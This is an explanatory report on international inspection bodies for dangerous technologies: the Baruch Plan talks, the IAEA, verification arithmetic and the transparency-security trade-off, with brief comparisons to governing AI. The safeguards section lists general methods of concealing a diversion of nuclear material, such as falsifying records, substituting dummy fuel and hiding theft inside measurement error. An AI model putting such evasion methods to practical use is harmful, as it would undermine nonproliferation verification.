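# International inspection and control bodies for dangerous technologies: what makes them credible to rival states

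## What an international control body does and why rivals distrust it

An international control body is an authority that monitors, inspects, licenses or owns a dangerous technology under an agreement between states. Governments consider creating one when they fear what a rival might do with the technology and would accept limits on themselves if they could be sure the rival kept to the same ones. Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Banning such plants would mean giving up the electricity generated from their fuel, so someone has to monitor what happens inside them.

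How much power such a body should have has long been debated. SIPRI's *Verification* recounts that the first American atomic energy plan, which Bernard Baruch presented in June 1946, would have entrusted every phase of the development and use of atomic energy to a single authority. Governments never created such an authority. The bodies they did create mostly do verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments.

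The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not using them to build weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical sites and oversees the destruction of declared weapons under a convention in force since 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) maintains a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions, though its treaty has never entered into force. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN set up an inspectorate, UNSCOM, succeeded in 1999 by UNMOVIC, to rid the country of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

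International control bodies cannot punish violators. *Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that even the IAEA, with 178 member states at the time, only supplies information to its members and to the UN Security Council, which may then impose sanctions or authorise force. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a secret programme while party to it until defectors exposed the programme.

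### What a distrustful government has to believe

In this report, a control body is credible if even a government that distrusts both its rival and the body itself has reason to rely on it. The government must believe that cheating will be detected in time, that nobody will use the inspections against it, and that violations will draw a response no matter who commits them.

A government can trust inspectors to detect violations and still doubt the rest of the regime, including how other states will respond. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness* makes this point about the nuclear regime, which depends both on the IAEA's ability to detect violations and on what other states do with its findings. Ifft, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran, calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes.

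Some simple arithmetic connects detection with punishment. Let p be the chance that a violation comes to light, G the gain from cheating undetected and L the loss if caught. A state that weighs only these things complies when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

Suppose a state gains 10 (G) if it cheats undetected and loses 5 (L) if it is caught. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the expected gain is 5 and the expected loss is 2.5, so the state cheats. It complies only when the probability of detection, p, exceeds G / (G + L), which is 10/15, or two thirds. If L rises to 20, a detection rate of just over one third is enough. If G rises to 95 while L stays at 5, inspectors must catch more than 95% of violations. A government that expects a technology to settle a rivalry for good is in roughly this position.

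The formula assumes that every cheat who is caught is punished. Let r be the chance that other governments act on the finding, and suppose that an unpunished cheat keeps the gain. Deterrence then requires the detection rate p multiplied by r to exceed two thirds. If r is 0.8, inspectors need a detection rate above five sixths, and if r is 0.6, even perfect detection would not deter cheating.

A high chance of detection is also worth little if the news arrives late. Breakout time is the time a state would need, once it decided to break the rules, to obtain the forbidden capability. The condition is

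detection time + response time < breakout time

If breakout takes twelve months, inspectors notice after three, and other governments need six to agree and act, three months remain. If breakout takes only six months, the same inspectors would still notice after three, but governments would act too late. The American negotiator Paul Nitze's 1980s definition of "effective verification" required that a militarily significant violation be detected early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit (quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*). So p in the first formula should count only the violations that inspectors find early enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to AI, arguing that if a regime discovers a forbidden training run (the computation that produces a model) after somebody has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes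 too late to serve as a warning.

None of these quantities can be measured directly. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley observes that each figure reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspection. According to the preface to Krass's 1985 book on verification, disputes about verification often hide a disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

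A deeper objection is that cheating may not benefit a state even when nobody notices. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race to artificial superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only for fear that the other is racing. In its example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice for any government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint above one in nine, and even rather poor verification would be enough for that. The result depends on the payoffs, however. A government confident that it could control the technology and use it to dominate its rival would value racing alone at far more than 10, and the earlier calculation with G and L would apply again.

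### The trade-off between transparency and security

According to the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, states find it hardest to believe that inspections won't be used against them. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, although rivals could in principle negotiate the same balance of power for less. Coe and Vaynman think that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for this, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting in enough inspectors. A full explanation must also cover why states refuse to let them in.

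In their model one state could arm and another watches it. In each period the first may invest in weapons at a cost k, with probability λ of success, and the watcher notices the investment with probability τ. A deal saves both of them the costs of arming and conflict; call the saving S. It is also the most that the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, a deal can hold when

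[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × W − k

where W is what the state would gain from being newly armed. The left side is the reward it can expect to forfeit, either because the watcher notices the programme or because the finished weapon appears. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. Take invented values of 20 for S, 100 for W and 2 for k. If a covert programme has a one in ten chance of success per period, the watcher must notice it at least one time in three. If the chance is one in five, the watcher must notice seven times in eight. Quick breakout calls for close inspection.

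Admitting inspectors makes a state more transparent, but it may also show the watcher where that state is weak. Beyond some degree of openness, the watcher would do better to exploit that knowledge than to keep the deal. An agreement therefore needs enough openness for the watcher to rely on the inspected state, but not so much that the inspected state can no longer rely on the watcher. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this transparency-security trade-off, some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat.

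Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Captured tapes record his officials discussing the danger to the regime, but Washington saw the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

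Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, where limits would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have revealed how weak its forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and given France reason to doubt British guarantees. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they could not accept such inspections themselves. The two sides reached agreement after the American officials narrowed their demand and devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

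This is good evidence that the trade-off is real and that officials saw it, but how much it explains is less certain. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings make up almost 40% of all military spending in two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the cases and is little evidence of how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The Iraqi case also rests on a counterfactual. Coe and Vaynman dispute the view of some scholars that inspectors could never have proved the absence of weapons, citing the Iraq Survey Group, which established the facts after the 2003 invasion. Because the group worked in an occupied country, its findings show that the facts were discoverable but leave open whether any sitting government could have tolerated that much inspection.

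Other scholars doubt that information is the main obstacle. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including gaining an advantage over the rival. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government bent on superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible. That reply seems too quick, since a rival has little reason to sign an agreement that leaves it inferior. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point to non-binding agreements and tacit restraint that worked without a treaty, so a count of formal deals understates how often states hold back. In her later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of interstate wars, and ties their timing to political upheaval inside the rival state. Upheaval makes an adversary's intentions harder to read, which can make a closely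 monitored deal worthwhile even if the risks of giving inspectors access haven't changed.

Coe and Vaynman grant that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off by looking at everything and reporting only whether the state is complying. But each side must then trust the third party to report what it finds and to keep spies out, and they cite UNSCOM as a body that failed to keep spies out. Dependence on outside intelligence gives rivals another reason for distrust. International organisations have tended to lag behind national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that states use to check compliance for themselves, and the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* puts the United States far ahead of every other country in these. A rival of the United States can therefore fairly ask whose intelligence the body is using. Better sensors would not remove the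 distrust, because *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that the same information can serve both verification and military advantage.

### Which technologies can be controlled

The trade-off is milder for some technologies than for others. In 2023, Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, proposed that two factors explain the difference. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. When the two look alike, inspectors need more access. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, an inspector who checks one thing also sees many others. Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies since the sixteenth century, which they counted as 29 cases because some changed category over time.

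| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Fewest obstacles to agreement |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Production of nuclear material | Intrusive inspection of a narrow field |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Reliance on intelligence, or inspection within set limits |
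| Hard to tell apart | High | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

The nuclear case shows why low integration matters. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets from their reactors. They raised no wider military concerns, because inspecting a reactor reveals little about an army. By contrast, three rounds of superpower talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement once spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it, and once armies and businesses both relied on satellites.

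This evidence has broad coverage, but it depends on judging each technology as high or low, and several causes often changed together. For example, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the move of missiles into silos, after which they no longer resembled space rockets on open pads. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so their effects cannot be separated in this case. Vaynman and Volpe also do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. They hold politics and the balance of power constant to isolate its effect.

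They place AI in the dead zone. That forecast goes beyond their data, which excluded components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons. In their chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, they allow that governments could choose to separate military from civilian AI more clearly, for instance by requiring distinct hardware for military AI. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts the dead-zone forecast for AI in general but rejects it for superintelligence, arguing that such a project would need the largest data centres and that no economy yet depends on its product. Daley is more cautious, because a cluster of thousands of chips is easy to see but may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. As a partial remedy, *The Manhattan Trap* proposes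 keeping the chips that train superintelligent systems away from those that run military AI.

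## The 1946 plans to put atomic energy under one authority

The first people to design a control body for atomic energy concluded that inspectors could not solve the problem of telling military uses from civilian ones. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of the new technology. The Soviet Union joined the effort in December, and in January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to draft proposals. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and American officials assumed that the commission would look to them for a plan. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that passed the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company; the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory; and three business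 executives. They finished in March after about seven weeks, and historians usually call the result the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the simplest scheme, in which each country would run its own reactors and enrichment plants, promise not to make bombs, and be checked by inspectors. They pointed out that civilian and weapons programmes follow the same path most of the way, so an inspector at a reactor that makes plutonium would see much the same machinery whatever the owner intended. No single checkpoint between mine and bomb was reliable enough, so inspectors would have to cover them all and know as much as the engineers they were watching. The consultants doubted that a body that only inspected could keep up, because its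 inspectors could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

Staffing an inspection system looked just as difficult. By one estimate, a single plant enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected such policing to bore good engineers and annoy everyone else, including Americans.

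The 1946 plans put most weight on rivalry. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong motive to start its own secret programme, even if the suspicion is wrong. As long as every country owned plants that it could convert to bomb-making, this suspicion would remain, and each question from an inspector would openly challenge the host's honesty.

The consultants' doubts about inspecting nationally owned plants were too pessimistic as a general rule, since the IAEA has inspected such plants for decades. But most of the countries it inspects have renounced nuclear weapons, whereas the consultants had to satisfy both the United States, which had the bomb, and the Soviet Union, which wanted it.

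### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and it alone could mine them or make bomb material from them. If anyone else opened a mine, that would be a "red light" in itself, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. The consultants argued that it is far easier to find an operation that should not exist than to judge whether a lawful one has an unlawful purpose.

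The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful for bombs only to someone who already has uranium. Rich deposits of either metal occur only under special geological conditions, so the Authority's surveyors could hope to rule out much of the world and ask for access to fewer places. Neither metal had much commercial use in 1946.

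To keep the Authority from swallowing a whole industry, the consultants divided the field by how much each activity would help a bomb-maker.

| Activity | Who would run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority | Every route to a bomb starts with uranium |
| Enriching uranium, making and extracting plutonium | The Authority | These plants produce bomb material |
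| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | It must be the first to recognise a new danger |
| Power reactors using denatured fuel | Countries or companies, under licence | Diverted fuel would take some two or three years to become a few bombs |
| Small research reactors | Countries or companies, under licence | They hold and produce too little material |
| Use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | They are no help in making weapons |

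The Authority would lease fuel to the licensed reactors while retaining ownership of it, and the leases would give its staff a right of entry. The staff would visit to offer engineering advice and would inspect the reactors at the same time. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the host government to admit the Authority's staff. Apart from the control of raw materials, the consultants expected to need no other large-scale inspection.

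The plan's weakest technical point was denaturing, which meant adding another isotope to the fuel so that it could run a reactor but not explode. The consultants admitted that a country with enough engineering skill could remove the additive, and they warned that the line between safe and dangerous would move. Doubts spread quickly. A press release of 9 April (State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946) announced that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had convened its leading scientists to assess how much safety denaturing offered. Zaidi and Dafoe, in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), conclude that the hope placed in denaturing was misguided. Even if it had worked, each kilowatt from a safe reactor would have required about one more from the dangerous plants that made its fuel, so the Authority would have owned roughly half of all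 nuclear power, inside national economies.

The authority would also have been unable to defend its property. The consultants thought that a UN guard could be little more than a token against the host country's army. They proposed to protect the plants and stockpiles by spreading them among countries, so that if a government seized those on its soil, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs.

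Putting plants in countries that had none would shorten the time those countries needed to build a bomb. The American delegate to the commission later estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years, while one that seized a working plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Because the plants would be international, a seizure would be detected almost immediately, leaving other governments most of the year to respond. The consultants had in mind that these governments would respond by taking over the plants in their own territory. If the plan failed, the great powers would therefore start an arms race from roughly equal positions. That was still better than the situation in 1946, when the only such plants were in the United States.

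### What Bernard Baruch changed and kept

In March 1946 President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, as the American delegate. Baruch presented his plan to the UN commission on 14 June. According to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority, its monopoly on dangerous activities and the plan to spread plants among countries. Zaidi and Dafoe think he handed mining and refining back to private industry, but his speech was vaguer. He said the Authority would bring uranium and thorium under its "dominion", and the form of control would depend on the deposit. He also told the delegates that the public had overestimated denaturing.

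His main addition was punishment. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- possessing or separating material fit for one;
- seizing the Authority's property;
- wilfully interfering with its work;
- running a dangerous project without its licence.

Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a penalty. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, arguing that the time between a violation and a bomb would be too short for debate.

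Baruch changed little in the order of steps. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full know-how once a system of control was working and the punishments were in place. Acheson's committee had already written that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop production at the start, and had left the date to the American government. The consultants had also reassured readers that if the plan collapsed midway, the plants would still be on American soil and the United States would still be ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe list among Baruch's crucial changes that a survey of Soviet resources would come first, which allowed the Americans to learn where the uranium was and then withdraw. But Barnard and colleagues had already called control of raw materials the Authority's first job, with surveys everywhere, so Baruch inherited that problem.

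The Americans offered to share some secret theory early, because delegates could not judge the plan without it. Acheson's committee estimated that releasing it might save a capable rival as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme.

### Gromyko's reply and three years of deadlock

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented his own draft treaty, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). It reversed the order of the American plan by starting with disarmament. Governments would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop making them and to destroy all stocks within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. The Australian delegation at the United Nations (1946) cabled home that Gromyko also wanted two committees, one to arrange exchanges of scientific information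 and the other to work out policing, control and sanctions. At that meeting, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico all supported the American approach.

Gromyko defended his draft over the summer. On 26 July he argued that nobody could reconcile making atomic bombs with using atomic energy only for peace, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a news report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Five days later he called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, another report in the archive. He also denied that he wanted only national action against violators, since the Security Council could impose sanctions. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Council.

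The Soviet position on control then shifted slowly. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a catalogue of Soviet documents, lists a cable to Stalin of 7 November 1946 in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed creating an institute for international control through the Security Council. In June 1947 the Soviet delegation submitted proposals for control. In an address to the General Assembly under the heading *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, a Soviet speaker called them fundamental rules and accused the United States of opposing them to protect its monopoly. When other governments discussed quotas for atomic production in 1948, Soviet delegates had instructions to treat quotas as useless without a ban on weapons. In January 1952, according to an American government chronology in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights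 group, the Soviet Union proposed that prohibition and strict control take effect at the same time, though it wanted limits on how far the control body could interfere.

On 30 December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the principles of the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood that there could be no agreement without Moscow. A few days earlier Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had telegraphed draft findings home. The text, published by the Wilson Center (1946), describes a treaty outlawing atomic weapons as an essential part of any control system. The two sides thus agreed on the goal of a ban but disagreed about what had to happen before it.

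*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes the later talks. The Security Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947. The commission's second report, that September, changed nothing, and in the third, in May 1948, the negotiators admitted a stalemate. In the Security Council, the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, attacked an American proposal, supported by most of the commission's members, to suspend the commission's work. The General Assembly pressed the negotiators to continue. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped in November.

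### What each side was afraid of

The American and Soviet governments disagreed most over ownership and access. American officials thought international ownership would give a clear warning of violations, which inspecting national plants could not do. Soviet leaders saw it as letting foreigners search their country for uranium and run factories on its soil. They feared that inspectors would locate targets for an attack and that openness would weaken the regime.

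The Soviet fear of attack was reasonable. Zaidi and Dafoe record that several American generals, including Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and that American planners struggled to choose targets for lack of intelligence. The Authority's surveys would have supplied some of that intelligence. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or see its atomic facilities bombed. Soviet officials also did not expect the Authority to be neutral. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, thought any such organisation would probably be American in reality.

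The Americans also had a weakness to hide. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve, to attack 17 Soviet cities, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. An honest inventory would have shown Stalin how few bombs the United States had despite its monopoly. The transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe therefore affected both sides.

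The quarrel over the veto was louder. Baruch thought penalties would be meaningless if a violator could block them. The Soviet Union could expect to lose almost any vote, as the ten-to-nothing count showed, and the veto was its only protection against a hostile majority. Reporters in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* expected Soviet delegates to argue that the American proposal violated the UN Charter.

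Several Americans thought Baruch was wrong to make an issue of the veto on punishment. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act, including by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. He was surely right about great powers. The United States could have tried to punish the Soviet Union despite a veto, and doing so would have been dangerous even with the Council's approval. But Wallace's argument covers only punishment, and Moscow also wanted a veto over the control system. In the earlier arithmetic, a veto on sanctions lowers r, the chance that anyone acts on a finding, which was already low for a great power. A veto on the inspectors' work would lower p, the chance of a finding. Later control bodies had to settle the same question in their voting rules.

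The two sides also disagreed about the order of steps. American officials would not give up their one great military advantage for a promise, particularly when their army was shrinking and the Soviet army could threaten western Europe. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States within three months, before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs. Moscow saw the American order as equally one-sided, and *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition. Wallace made much the same argument to Truman. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the Americans were asking it to show both before they decided whether to keep playing.

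The consultants' most serious mistake was to treat the timetable as a matter for negotiators. They thought it might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. A country that reveals its mines and laboratories cannot hide them again, whereas one that stops making bombs can restart as long as it keeps the plants. The American disclosures were also irreversible, but at first they consisted of theory, much of which foreign scientists already knew. Later agreements dealt with this imbalance by matching each side's steps more closely.

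### Why the talks failed

Bad design only partly explains the plan's failure. Denaturing was a poor foundation, and the consultants never settled what should happen to existing bombs. But ten governments accepted the basic plan despite these gaps, and the main Soviet objections concerned other issues. The design did contribute to the failure because its timetable and access requirements meant the weaker side had to expose itself first.

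Baruch and his advisers made a Soviet refusal easier to justify. He refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the consultants' report, and having told the American public that the veto clause was vital, he left himself little room to give way. His advisers leaked their rejection of Gromyko's plan to the press soon after the talks began. But even if Baruch had dropped the veto clause in June, the disputes he had inherited over ownership and the order of steps would still have remained.

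Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and historians doubt that he would have agreed to any form of control. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, adding that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The Maryland collection shows that Stalin and Molotov watched the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin's unwillingness to accept control is the strongest single explanation for the plans' failure, though the evidence is limited. Gromyko was speaking from memory, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Soviet work on the bomb continued during the talks, but this proves little because American work did too.

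American insincerity is better documented, but it varied between people and over time. The consultants meant what they wrote. Truman was interested early in 1946 but had lost interest by midyear, about the time Baruch gave his speech. From then on, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, both governments negotiated largely for propaganda. Baruch's team preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the United States to lead in atomic weapons for decades. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer wanted his government to withdraw from the talks.

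Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than one sufficient cause, and the record supports them. Stalin's determination to have a bomb was probably enough to prevent an agreement, and so was the American refusal to stop building bombs first. Nobody can know how firm Stalin's position would have been against a different offer. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, had suggested a direct bargain in which the Soviet Union would refrain from atomic development, while the West shared peaceful applications and agreed not to use the bomb. He did not consider how compliance would be checked, so the bargain might well have collapsed. But unlike Baruch's plan, it would have required both sides to hold back at the same time.

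### How well Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons hold up

Zaidi and Dafoe studied these years for possible lessons about controlling later technologies, including AI. Their lesson about secrecy has the firmest support. Groves controlled the facts that others needed to judge how long the American monopoly would last, and he usually said it would last twenty years. Few people could question his estimate because it relied on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. In September 1944 the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. Secrecy had helped the wrong estimate gain acceptance, and a government that expects to lead for twenty years has much less reason to bargain than one that expects to lead for four.

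They also find that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough. The United States formally offered to put its atomic plants under international ownership, which would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because by the December vote the American government no longer expected to have to honour the offer. Their view that the support of realists, people who judge policy by national power, may be crucial has a similar weakness. Baruch made the plan acceptable to Congress partly by adding terms that Moscow was bound to refuse.

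The record of technical experts is mixed. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants, who knew little about atomic energy, and without him there would have been no detailed plan, but he also suggested denaturing. Politicians plainly watched public opinion, but it gave them no clear direction. In polls of September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, and 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.

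Zaidi and Dafoe document muddled policymaking, from rival committees to war planners who did not know how many bombs they had. But the muddle explains little about the outcome, since they think a better process would probably not have produced an agreement. The deeper obstacle, in their view, was that any monitoring thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have looked like a mortal threat to Soviet leaders. That explanation is convincing for 1946, but the obstacle was not permanent. Soviet leaders accepted inspectors under the missile treaty of 1987, when they had a vast arsenal of their own and much less to fear from inspection. Rough equality in military power is one of the conditions that Zaidi and Dafoe think might have made a bargain possible in the 1940s.

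One reason for caution in applying any of this to AI is that the episode is a single case. The differences between atomic energy and AI matter most for international ownership. In 1946 governments ran the whole field and there was hardly any civilian industry to take over, so the Authority would have displaced few owners outside the American programme. Private companies build most AI, and businesses around the world already depend on it, so the international monopoly on advanced AI that some people now propose would be a much larger confiscation than anything Baruch asked for.

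## What inspectors may count, visit and sample

Under the IAEA's system, countries own the dangerous plants and inspectors check them, an arrangement the American consultants of 1946 thought hopeless. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China renounces nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Safeguards are a system of declarations, accounting and inspection. For two decades inspectors mostly checked that the material a state had declared was still where it should be. Since the 1990s they have also tried to show that the state declared all of it, which is much harder.

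### From declaration to conclusion

The state first gives the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and the design of each facility, then reports every change. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), full accounting begins only once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. It therefore mostly excludes mines, which the 1946 plan put first.

Inspectors check the reports much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each part of a plant they calculate

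material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In a store of fuel assemblies, the difference between the amount of nuclear material recorded and the amount found should be zero, because anyone can count assemblies. In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, it almost never is. Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb, so someone could steal small amounts over time without the loss exceeding the measurement error. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists this among the known ways to conceal a diversion, along with falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel, and borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have gone. Better measurement can only partly solve the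 problem, so inspectors at such plants also rely on instruments that monitor the process itself.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. If a container's seal is intact and the camera shows that nobody moved it, the last measurement still holds. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), these systems worked more than 99.9% of the time, and image-recognition software now helps review the footage at several Canadian facilities. However, seals and cameras depend on the host state's consent. If a state removes the cameras, as Iran did in 2022, inspectors may never be able to reconstruct what happened while the cameras were gone.

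On routine visits, inspectors compare serial numbers, weigh containers, measure radiation and take small samples. A network of 26 laboratories, including some in the United States, Russia and China, analyses the samples, so rival governments do not have to rely on one country's chemists.

Back in Vienna, a group of IAEA staff compares the state's reports with the inspection results, satellite images, trade data and other outside information, looking for contradictions. The IAEA then publishes a conclusion for each state, and the wording depends on how much its inspectors were entitled to see. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, with these results:

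| States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|
| 75 with an Additional Protocol and a finished evaluation | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| 61 with an Additional Protocol and an unfinished evaluation | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| 31 without an Additional Protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | The particular items under safeguards remained in peaceful use |
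| The five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful use, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| 15 with an outdated agreement for states with little nuclear material | None |

The Additional Protocol is a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The difference between "all" and "declared" material is important because a conclusion about declared material does not rule out undeclared activity. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA considers very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. For 2023 the IAEA still concluded that Syria's declared material had remained in peaceful use, which was consistent with its evidence but gave Syria's neighbours little reassurance.

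The table offers great powers even less reassurance. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states gives the IAEA a list of facilities, the agency selects some of them, and the state may withdraw material from safeguards. In 2023 the agency applied safeguards at ten facilities across all five countries. Safeguards therefore have hardly any record of reassuring the United States and Russia, or the United States and China, about each other.

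The whole system is small. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) lists a proposed safeguards budget for 2026 of €172.4 million, out of €439.0 million in members' assessed contributions. The IAEA also spent €28.4 million from governments' voluntary payments on safeguards in 2023. It has complained that its funding has not kept pace with the growing amount of material and number of facilities it must cover.

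### How much is enough for a bomb

Inspectors need to know how large a loss to look for. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

Both figures include an allowance for material lost in conversion and manufacturing, so neither is a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg, so 8 kg is roughly the amount in a first-generation weapon plus waste. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, the threshold rises to 75 kg of uranium-235, because a cheat would still have to enrich it further, which would leave some of the isotope behind.

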